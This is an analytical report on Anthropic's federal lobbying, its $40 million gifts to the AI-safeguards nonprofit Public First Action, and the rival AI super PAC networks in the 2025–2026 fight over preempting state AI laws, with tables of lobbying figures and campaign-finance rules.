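# Anthropic's political spending and the rival AI super PACs of 2025–2026

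## The fight over AI rules and the kinds of political money in it

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, sharply increased its political spending in 2025 and 2026. It spent more on lobbying in Washington, and in February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger safeguards on AI. A rival network, Leading the Future, spent heavily to promote a single set of light national rules. Both sides put money into the November 2026 midterm elections, which decided control of Congress.

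Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. The two companies compete for customers, staff and investors. They also disagree about how far government should control AI, as WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) described. The main donors to Leading the Future include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and many other technology companies.

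### Whether Washington should override the states

Congress has passed no general law on the safety of advanced AI, and some states have written their own. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish information on their safeguards and report safety incidents. The Constitution allows Congress to override such laws, which is called preemption. A federal law can leave room for stricter state laws by setting a floor, or rule them out by setting a ceiling. It can also bar states from regulating without setting any federal rules in place of theirs.

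Those who want a single national framework argue that fifty different sets of state rules would slow development and give China an advantage. They cite the number of AI bills state legislators introduced in 2025, which was well over a thousand according to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026). Most bills never become law, so that number overstates the present burden, but a company selling nationwide does have to meet the strictest rule that passes. Defenders of state laws, whose case the Texas Tribune also set out, answer that states can fit rules to local needs and act faster than a gridlocked Congress, and the record since 2025 supports their point about gridlock.

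House Republicans made the first serious attempt at preemption in the spring of 2025, when they put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into that year's budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, pushed a Senate version that tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Neither version included a federal safety standard to replace the state laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The count overstates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and supporters of the moratorium, including Cruz, voted to remove it.

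Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and gave up in early December. On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it thought too onerous. States with laws on that list risked losing some broadband grants. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft legislation. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress an outline urging it to override burdensome state laws in favour of a "minimally burdensome national standard".

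In the summer of 2026, the proposals' sponsors began to offer federal duties for AI developers in exchange for overriding state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* described a bipartisan draft from June that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In July, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and several colleagues, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, sponsored a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traced it to a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors proposed independent audits, incident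 reports and risk-management plans, with heavier duties for larger developers.

The override stayed in the bill and reduced support for it. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed parts of the text but objected to the preemption language and the lack of any channel for whistleblowers. Some Democrats also disliked the preemption language. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support by mid-September. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, which leaves room for a deal on a strong one.

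Meanwhile, senators were negotiating a tougher bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters account of talks between Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of some unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Reuters relied on aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks because the senators had not published a text. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz told the reporters that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

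Democrats then won majorities in both chambers. As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted neither preemption nor a federal safety standard. In a letter of 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) asked the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". He wanted outside evaluation of AI models and clear rules to hold companies accountable, and he suggested that the Senate consider banning systems that improve themselves without human control. He did not mention state laws. Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Also on 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, but not yet the full text, according to Targeted News Service.

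Democrats can't pass any of this alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Hickenlooper expected his party to hold 56 seats at most. Trump, who in September called the alarm over AI a "hoax", can veto any bill that passes, and McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expected stiff opposition from the administration. Preemption is the obvious concession for Republicans to seek in return for their votes, so the Senate is likely to face that question again in 2027, after seeming to settle it in July 2025.

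### The channels of political money

Companies and their executives can try to influence that outcome in five main ways, and federal law treats each differently. The table gives the rules for federal elections in the 2025–2026 cycle. States set their own rules for state races.

| Channel | Who may pay or give | Limits | What the public learns, and when | What the money may buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
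| Lobbying | Any company, group or person | None on the total | Spending and topics, in reports due 20 days after each quarter | Contact with lawmakers and officials about policy |
| Corporate PAC | A company's executives, other employees and shareholders, from their own pockets | $5,000 a year from each person; for an established PAC, $5,000 to each candidate per election | Donors above $200 a year and all gifts to candidates, in monthly or quarterly reports in an election year | Direct gifts to candidates and parties |
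| Super PAC | Individuals, companies, unions and nonprofits, but no foreign nationals or federal contractors | None | Donors above $200 a year, in periodic reports; large election spending, within 24 or 48 hours | Independent expenditures; no gifts to candidates and no coordination with them |
| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Individuals, companies and other groups | None on gifts; election work may not be the group's primary activity | A yearly tax return without donors' names | Lobbying, advertising on issues, some election spending, gifts to super PACs |
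| Personal gifts | US citizens and permanent residents | $3,500 to each candidate per election; $5,000 a year to an ordinary PAC; none to a super PAC | Name, employer and occupation of donors above $200, in the recipient's reports | Whatever the recipient may lawfully do |

Lobbying is the steadiest of the five, because it goes on between elections. A company with its own lobbyists must register with Congress once it expects to spend more than $16,000 on them in a quarter. Its reports list the bills and subjects its lobbyists raised and the chambers or agencies they contacted. The company does not have to name the individual officials or disclose its position on a bill, so a reader may learn that a firm lobbied on preemption but not whether it was for or against. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according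 to Issue One, a group that works to reduce the role of money in politics.

Since 1907 federal law has forbidden corporations to give their own money to federal candidates. They can legally set up a corporate PAC instead. The company pays the committee's running costs, and employees and shareholders supply the money that goes to candidates. Their donations must be voluntary, and the company may not reimburse them. The PAC can give each candidate up to $5,000 per election, which is small compared with the cost of a congressional campaign, so the gift mostly brings goodwill and perhaps a meeting.

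Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that corporations may spend without limit on independent expenditures, meaning spending that urges a candidate's election or defeat without coordination with any candidate. A federal appeals court then lifted the cap on contributions to groups that make only such expenditures. Super PACs must disclose their donors, but many report only twice in a year without a federal general election, so a committee that opened in August 2025 could wait until the end of January 2026 to name its donors. They must report independent expenditures sooner, within 48 hours for those of $10,000 or more and, in the last weeks before an election, within 24 hours for those of $1,000 or more.

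A 501(c)(4) is named after the section of the tax code that exempts "social welfare" organisations. The Internal Revenue Service lets these groups take part in elections as long as this is not their primary activity, but it sets no fixed percentage for that test. A group's tax return for a calendar year is due the following May, or November with an extension, long after the election. The return shows the public its income and spending but not its donors' names. When the nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC lists the nonprofit as the donor, so the original donors may remain unknown. However, the nonprofit must name to the Federal Election Commission anyone who gave specifically to pay for election spending. Donors can also disclose their gifts voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it announced its gift to Public First Action.

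Personal gifts are the oldest route and still an important one. The limit on gifts to a candidate applies separately to the primary and the general election, so an executive can give one candidate $7,000 over a normal campaign. Gifts to super PACs have no limit. Campaigns report the employers of their larger donors, so journalists can add up what a company's staff gave, but that total reflects many individual decisions and may not reflect company policy.

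### The Fairshake model

Until recently Silicon Valley relied mostly on executives' gifts and corporate PACs, according to Katie Harbath, a consultant who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years. The cryptocurrency industry showed what a super PAC could do when it funded Fairshake, which drew most of its money from the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and from Andreessen Horowitz. Fairshake and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections. One affiliate backed Republicans and another backed Democrats, so that some members of the winning party would owe the industry something whichever party won. The ads rarely mentioned cryptocurrency, which few voters cared about.

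Fairshake also punished opponents. It spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat who ran in California's Senate primary, and about $40 million in Ohio to unseat Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Both lost, though either might have lost anyway, since Porter was already behind in the polls and Ohio had been moving towards the Republicans for years. The spending can still deter other politicians if they believe it was decisive. Coinbase pledged another $25 million for the 2026 elections before the 2024 vote, and in July 2025 Congress passed the industry's first major law, on stablecoins, with votes from both parties.

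Both AI networks adopted this design. Leading the Future works through American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats. Public First Action's allied super PACs are Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans, and Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats. The Texas Tribune found that most of the ads AI super PACs ran in Texas did not mention AI. One ad for the Republican Chris Gober presented him as a "MAGA warrior".

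Experts disagree about how such spending influences Congress. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the technology industry, told WYSU that a single junior member has little effect on legislation and that much of the purpose is to send a message to other candidates. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice similarly told the Texas Tribune that lawmakers may be afraid to oppose the spenders if they expect them to spend again at the next election. Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, saw intimidation as less of a factor. In his view, the super PACs choose candidates who already agree with them, and their influence depends on which party holds the majority and where the new members end up sitting. Both accounts can be right, since the same ads can help elect a super PAC's allies and make other lawmakers afraid to oppose it.

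Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, met almost no organised opposing money, so a politician who crossed it had to face its ads alone. In the fight over AI rules, a candidate whom Leading the Future attacks may have a rival network, backed by Anthropic's money, paying for ads in reply. That weakens the threat, and it is the main argument for seeing Anthropic's spending as a counterweight, meaning money that offsets opposing money and leaves policy less lopsided than it would otherwise be. But Anthropic is also a company that the new rules would bind, and it is paying to help elect the people who will write them. Critics see a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry or firm steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

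## What Anthropic pays for lobbying and what its lobbyists ask for

Anthropic began lobbying in Washington in 2023 and spent about $210,000 that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It spent $3.1 million in all of 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

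Anthropic first spent $1 million on lobbying in a single quarter in the summer of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025). It spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026) and $1.56 million in the same quarter of 2026 (Issue One, cited in Munis, *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, it spent $1.97 million of the $3.17 million reported for Anthropic and OpenAI together (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026).

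| Period | Anthropic's federal lobbying | Basis and rival figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.21 million | Washington Examiner |
| 2024 | $0.7 million to $1.3 million | Estimate from the Washington Examiner's totals |
| 2025, first quarter | $0.36 million | Axios |
| 2025, second quarter | $0.92 million | Axios |
| 2025, third quarter | $1.0 million | Axios; the Washington Examiner has $1.18 million |
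| 2025, fourth quarter | About $0.8 million | The year's total less the other three quarters; the Washington Examiner has $1.1 million |
| All of 2025 | $3.1 million | Axios |
| 2026, first quarter | $1.56 million | Munis |
| 2026, second quarter | $1.97 million | Stan |
| 2026, third quarter | $2.0 million to $2.9 million | Estimate from totals for three companies |

The Washington Examiner counted $180,000 in lobbying spending by Anthropic for the first quarter of 2024 and an increase in every later quarter, so the year's total was more than $720,000. It also counted just over $5.1 million from 2023 to the end of 2025. Subtracting the spending for 2023 and at least $3.6 million for 2025 leaves no more than about $1.3 million for 2024.

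The estimate for the third quarter of 2026 is less certain. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news arm of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), counted about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, put the same three companies at nearly $6 million and reported a record for each. If each did set a record, Anthropic spent more than $1.97 million, OpenAI more than $1.2 million and Nvidia more than the $1.9 million it had spent a year before. With a $6 million total, those minimums for OpenAI and Nvidia leave at most $2.9 million for Anthropic. If Anthropic's spending grew by 23%, the rate POGO found for the three companies combined, it reached about $2.4 million. Even $1.97 million would bring Anthropic's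 spending for the first nine months of 2026 to $5.5 million, over three-quarters more than in all of 2025.

### Why published totals differ

Most of the disagreement comes from how the law divides the reporting. A company with its own lobbyists reports a single sum that covers their pay, its overheads and the fees it pays to outside lobbying firms. Each outside firm also reports what the client paid it. If a company spends $800,000 on its own staff and $200,000 on a firm, it will report $1 million and the firm will report $200,000. Adding the two gives $1.2 million, which counts the firm's fee twice.

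Such double counting probably explains why the Washington Examiner's figures for late 2025 are higher than Axios's. It may also explain POGO's total. A 23% rise to $7.5 million implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, but the separate figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia add up to less than $5.2 million.

Analysts also differ in what they count as a company or an industry. Alphabet files through several subsidiaries. Munis reported $4.13 million in lobbying for the whole group in the first quarter of 2026, while Axios reported $2.9 million for Google. Issue One counted $50.9 million for four companies in 2025 and $71 million for eight. Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* relayed the second figure. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* used a broader measure and reported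 that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million that year from AI-related work for all clients.

### Anthropic beside its rivals

The next table compares Anthropic's spending with that of five other companies, in millions of dollars. The early 2026 figures for Microsoft and Nvidia come from an Issue One list reprinted in Tech Oversight's *$653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists* (2026). Most of the others come from the Axios reports.

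| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Google | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.57 |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.69 |
| Nvidia | 1.9 | 1.3 | Less than 1.97 |
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | Less than 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.2 |

Andreessen Horowitz, a main donor to Leading the Future, spent $1.3 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, a little more than Anthropic. It was the firm's first quarter above $1 million, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) listed the firm among the companies that raised their lobbying budgets that year. The firm's lobbyists worked on cryptocurrency, tax and financial technology as well as AI.

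Anthropic's growth rates look dramatic because it spent so little at first. Axios calculated a rise of 344%, or about $1.2 million, between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. Meta cut its spending by about $900,000 over the same period and still spent four and a half times as much as Anthropic. The Washington Examiner reported growth of 511% "over the course of" Trump's second term, but measured from the first quarter of 2024, which ended seven months before he won the election.

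Other newcomers also increased their lobbying quickly. Nvidia's spending rose nearly eightfold in 2025, to almost $5 million, and OpenAI's rose by about 70%, to just under $3 million. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, more than tripled its spending in the year to early 2026. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* summarised a Financial Times report in which lobbyists and political experts saw AI companies building a permanent presence in Washington as they faced more political fights.

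Anthropic spent over 50% more on lobbying than OpenAI in each of the first two quarters of 2026, and it had passed Nvidia by March. It is now a substantial lobbying power, though a mid-sized one by the standards of the technology industry. Lobbying is the smaller part of its political spending, since it gave $40 million to Public First Action, roughly four times what it spent on federal lobbying from 2023 to September 2026.

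It is much harder to tell who spends the most on AI rules alone. Meta's lobbyists also work on child safety and privacy, and Microsoft's on tax and software patents. Each company reports one sum for all its subjects, so the table can't show whether Meta or Google outspends Anthropic on the laws they disagree about, or by how much.

### The subjects in the filings

Anthropic's lobbying reports for the third quarter of 2025 and the first half of 2026 cover a wide range of subjects, including rules that Anthropic itself would have to follow. Its lobbyists worked on AI safety standards in the second quarter of 2026, when senators and House members were drafting duties for the largest developers. In 2025 they worked on matters involving the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. They also lobbied on Trump's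 order against "woke AI", which sets conditions for the models that federal agencies buy. Cybersecurity, another subject from 2026, is harder to classify because the word could cover both security duties for developers and the sale of AI tools to defend government networks.

Anthropic also lobbies on rules for other companies. In 2025 it lobbied on the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make American chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD offer their products to American buyers before foreign ones. Anthropic needs enormous numbers of advanced chips, so it would benefit. It also lobbied on the Commerce Department's export controls, which limit the chips that Chinese AI developers can buy. Anthropic publicly favours tight limits and presents them as a matter of national security, but they also hold back some of its competitors. A theory of regulatory capture would predict that Anthropic would seek a rule that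 costs it nothing and hampers its rivals, although someone with no stake in the company could want the same rule for security reasons.

Nvidia also lobbied on export controls, and by early 2026 it was having more success than Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts* noted that the Trump administration had approved sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China, and that lawmakers had dropped limits on such sales from the annual defence bill. Nvidia outspent Anthropic in 2025, but the administration was also willing to listen to it, and the filings don't show how much each factor mattered.

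In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself, its models went offline, and its executives had to negotiate with the government, according to Axios. Anthropic's lobbying report for that quarter lists export controls among its main subjects. In 2025 the term had referred to chips for China, but by June 2026 Anthropic was also defending its own products.

Much of Anthropic's other lobbying concerns ordinary business with the federal government, a very large customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and in August the company offered its Claude products to all three branches of government for $1. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over what the military could do with Claude in classified work, and the dispute went to court. Anthropic's first-quarter lobbying report lists Defense Department procurement,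 "acceptable use policy" and supply-chain risk, a label the department can use to shut a supplier out of contracts. Axios identified these subjects as the heart of the dispute. They are commercial matters for Anthropic, but they also raise the public question of whether a supplier may limit how the armed forces use its technology.

Anthropic's lobbying on energy infrastructure and permitting is mostly commercial, since both affect how quickly anyone can build and power the data centres that its models run on. It also lobbied on AI in health care and on money for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that applies AI to scientific research. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI labs also took up antitrust law in the third quarter of 2026.

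The timing of the increases suggests possible reasons for them. Anthropic's spending more than doubled in the second quarter of 2025, while the House was passing the moratorium on state AI laws, which the company opposed. It nearly doubled again in the first quarter of 2026, during the fight with the Pentagon, and rose another 26% in the quarter when the Commerce Department imposed its controls. The first increase fits the view of Anthropic as a counterweight to the companies that wanted the moratorium. The later ones look more like a firm defending its revenue, a common reason to lobby that has little to do with either capture or AI safety. But timing is weak evidence, and the company may have planned to expand its Washington office anyway.

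### Whom Anthropic hires

Anthropic recruits lobbyists from both parties. Rachel Appleton, its first in-house lobbyist, was previously a lawyer in Biden's Justice Department and a Democratic counsel on the Senate Judiciary Committee. Mary Croghan, another in-house lobbyist, previously worked as a senior Republican aide on the judiciary committee and in the White House. People with such careers know the staff who draft bills.

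Most of the money that the Washington Examiner traced from Anthropic to outside lobbying firms went to Republican ones. The company had paid nearly $1 million since 2023 to Acquia Group and Continental Strategy, both founded by Republican lobbyists, and about a quarter of that to Tower 19, which has ties to Democrats. It had also just hired another Democratic firm, Avenue Solutions. This spending contrasts with the accusation by David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, that Anthropic retained liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda". Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2025, so a company that wanted access had good reason to hire Republican firms whatever its own politics, and the payments don't show what the firms asked for.

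Rival AI companies sometimes hire the same lobbying firms. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted 307 lobbyists for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026. Thirty of them worked at firms that represented at least two of the six. Alphabet had 88 lobbyists and Meta had 86. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026) put the total at 324 in the next quarter, about one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress.

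### What the filings leave out

Companies don't have to disclose their positions, so OpenAI and Google, which supported the moratorium on state laws, could describe their lobbying on it in the same few words as Anthropic, which opposed it. Readers can learn the companies' positions only from public statements, letters to Congress or the accounts of people who attended the meetings.

The industry's lobbying total is therefore a risky measure of its opposition to regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But the total he was commenting on included Anthropic's spending, and POGO noted that some companies favour more oversight. Steinhauser may be right about where most of the money is, but the lobbying reports don't show whether he is.

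Descriptions in the reports can also be too vague to be useful. The lobbying firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck described its work for Nvidia as covering issues "related to international trade in the semiconductor industry", which could mean almost any rule on chip exports. By law, an employee counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their time for that employer over three months, so a chief executive can meet senators without being listed as a lobbyist. The reports also exclude advertising and general public relations.

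The federal totals in the tables don't include state lobbying, which companies disclose under each state's own rules. Munis described how Anthropic and OpenAI backed opposing bills in Illinois in the spring of 2026. OpenAI supported a measure to shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for certain disasters, including ones that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people. Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would make developers publish safety and child-protection plans and set up a system for reporting incidents.

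## Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action and its staff's own donations

Most of Anthropic's political money has gone to the nonprofit Public First Action. The company gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Announcing the first gift on 12 February, Anthropic (2026) said the nonprofit would educate the public about AI, promote safeguards and help keep America ahead. The company argued that AI was improving very quickly with no federal framework for governing it, and cited a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

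Anthropic said "vast resources" had gone to political organisations that opposed its aims, while few groups were trying to "mobilize people and politicians who understand what's at stake". It expected Public First Action to fill that gap. Anticipating the charge of self-interest, it said the rules it favoured would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. It also said transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, which would spare smaller competitors.

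By the second announcement, on 21 July, Anthropic (2026) wanted more from government than transparency, including a way to block dangerous models. As a sign of how fast the risks were growing, it cited its own model Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. It called the donation one way to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate". It also said that Public First Action could use neither gift to "influence the election of any candidate for federal, state, or local office", a condition it had not mentioned in February.

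### Public First Action and its super PACs

Former congressmen Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First Action in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). *Public First*, a page in Citation Needed's tracker of political spending, lists Carson as the head of the group's Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, and Stewart as the head of its Republican one, Defending Our Values. The third super PAC, Public First PAC, is bipartisan. It has made no independent expenditures and passes most of its money to the other two.

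Carson told the New York Times in February that his group had raised nearly $50 million. On 30 June the organisers put the total at more than $80 million, including $20 million from the previous ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). They attributed the surge to a backlash against super PACs that attack supporters of AI regulation. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had not given again by then, so the new money came from other donors. Anthropic's second gift would have taken the total past $100 million in July.

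Nobody outside the group can check these totals. A spokesman did not answer when reporters asked whether Carson's February figure covered only the nonprofit or also its super PACs. Anthropic is the only donor to have announced its gifts. Carson said other donors work for OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026).

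The super PACs do have to publish their accounts. The next table shows their income up to 30 September 2026 and their independent expenditures up to the start of December, in millions of dollars. The figures come from *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) and *Public First* (2026), three pages of a tracker kept by Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI.

| Super PAC | From Public First Action | From Public First PAC | From others (the remainder) | Total raised | Independent expenditures |
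|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | 15.40 | 4.05 | 1.29 | 20.74 | 18.49 |
| Defending Our Values | 7.94 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 8.41 | 7.88 |
| Public First PAC | 1.00 | – | 3.91 | 4.91 | 0 |

The three super PACs raised $29.7 million in total, after subtracting the money that Public First PAC passed on, which would otherwise be counted twice. The nonprofit supplied $24.3 million of that total, or 82%. In a Bellingcat investigation, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) found the same transfers in federal records.

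Voters therefore can't see who paid for most of the network's campaign ads. In late April, after at least $5.5 million had passed through the nonprofit, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* called the nonprofit a "dark money" vehicle. The article described the secrecy as ironic for a group that demands transparency from AI companies, and contrasted it with Leading the Future, which names the donors to its super PACs. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave Public First PAC $500,000 under his own name, replied that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is common in Washington, but the secrecy matters more here because, if Public First Action kept to Anthropic's condition, all $24.3 million came from donors the public can't identify.

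### When Anthropic disclosed the restriction

In February, much of the press reported that Anthropic was paying to elect candidates. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) attributed this claim to the company's statement, which did not contain it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) made the claim in its headline, and Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) wrongly called the group a super PAC. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* was more careful and described an advocacy group with ties to super PACs. A week later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that a committee "backed by Anthropic" was spending $450,000 to support Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in Manhattan.

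The mistake was easy to make because Anthropic had compared Public First Action with the political organisations on the other side, the best known of which was a super PAC. Birnbaum, in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, also reported that on the day of the announcement Public First Action launched ads supporting Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee. Its Republican super PAC announced ads for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska at the same time. But neither Anthropic nor Public First Action disclosed the restriction for two months, while prominent outlets kept reporting that the company's money would pay for campaigns.

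The restriction became public in mid-April, after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* quoted a spokesperson as saying Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". A spokesman for Public First Action's side confirmed the restriction to CNBC in early July, and Anthropic included it in its own announcement on 21 July. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) then described the recipient as a "lobbying organization". But in late September, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) still counted Anthropic among donors who had given over $180 million "in an open effort to elect candidates".

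The ban described in April covered only "federal elections," which would have left the nonprofit free to spend Anthropic's money on state races, including Blackburn's. The July statement also ruled out spending on state and local races, and it covered both gifts. The spokesperson in April may have been answering only a question about the contractor law, which applies just to federal elections, or the two sides may have tightened the terms afterwards. The gift agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, or whether any of Anthropic's money paid for the Blackburn ads.

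The contractor law may also explain why Anthropic attached the condition. Because of the company's Pentagon agreement, a gift to influence a federal election could have been illegal. Anthropic would have needed a condition like this even if it wanted to help elect candidates, so the restriction is weak evidence that it preferred to stay out of elections.

The agreement also leaves some room for advertising about politicians. In the spring, Public First Action ran ads saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards. Transformer noted that such an ad may not count as political activity under tax rules, because it doesn't tell viewers how to vote. The nonprofit has also registered with the Federal Election Commission as a sponsor of "electioneering communications", according to the FEC's *Public First Action Inc*. These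 are broadcast ads that name a federal candidate shortly before an election and reach voters in that race. They can praise a candidate without asking for a vote. Whether Anthropic's money may pay for them depends on how the agreement defines influencing an election.

### Whether the restriction changed election spending

A gift restricted to one use can free other money for another. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by 30 June. Anthropic had given $20 million of that. The other $60 million was more than twice the $24.3 million the nonprofit had passed to its super PACs by the end of September, so it could have funded those transfers without using Anthropic's money. Even if the $80 million included the roughly $5.4 million that donors gave directly to the super PACs, the nonprofit still had nearly $55 million from other donors.

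If those donors attached no conditions of their own, Anthropic's restriction did not limit election spending. The gift may even have increased it, depending on what Public First Action would have done without the money. If it would have sent its super PACs $24.3 million anyway, the gift added nothing to election spending and raised the amount left for education, lobbying and running costs from $35.7 million to $55.7 million.

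Suppose instead that Public First Action was determined to spend $55.7 million on its other work. Without Anthropic's first gift, it would have had only $4.3 million for the super PACs, so the gift made the other $20 million of transfers possible. The super PACs' filings would look the same in both cases, and the effect could be anything from zero to $20 million. Anthropic's second gift could have freed more money in the same way, but only for transfers made after July.

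Citation Needed's list of donations shows that the nonprofit had sent its super PACs just $50,000 before Anthropic announced its first gift. It then sent them $5.5 million between 17 and 24 February. The timing suggests that the gift may have freed other money. But Texas and North Carolina held primaries on 3 March, and the super PACs supported candidates in both states, so the nonprofit had a good reason to move money that month anyway.

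Anthropic's gifts may also help Public First Action comply with tax law. The primary-activity rule is usually read to mean that election work must stay below half of a 501(c)(4)'s spending. On that reading, a nonprofit that sends $24.3 million to super PACs must spend more than $24.3 million on non-election work. Anthropic's $40 million is all for non-election work, so it could satisfy the test by itself. Public First Action could also have met the test with its other donors' $60 million, if it was willing to spend enough of that money outside elections.

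The network's autumn spending suggests that it did not have plenty of unrestricted money. Carson told CNBC in July that the group planned to spend in 50 to 60 races. By December its super PACs had spent on 16 candidates, and at the end of September they had less than $2 million left together. Some of the other donors may also have restricted their gifts, or not yet paid what they had pledged. Carson may also have decided to save money for later fights or spend it on persuasion. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, reported on the nonprofit's campaign to win Republicans over to AI safeguards, announced four days before Anthropic's second gift. Anthropic's condition would allow its money to fund such work.

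Only the nonprofit's internal records could settle the matter, because they would show what it had budgeted before Anthropic's gift, what conditions other donors set and which ads it charged to Anthropic's money. Its 2026 tax return will report its political spending but none of those details.

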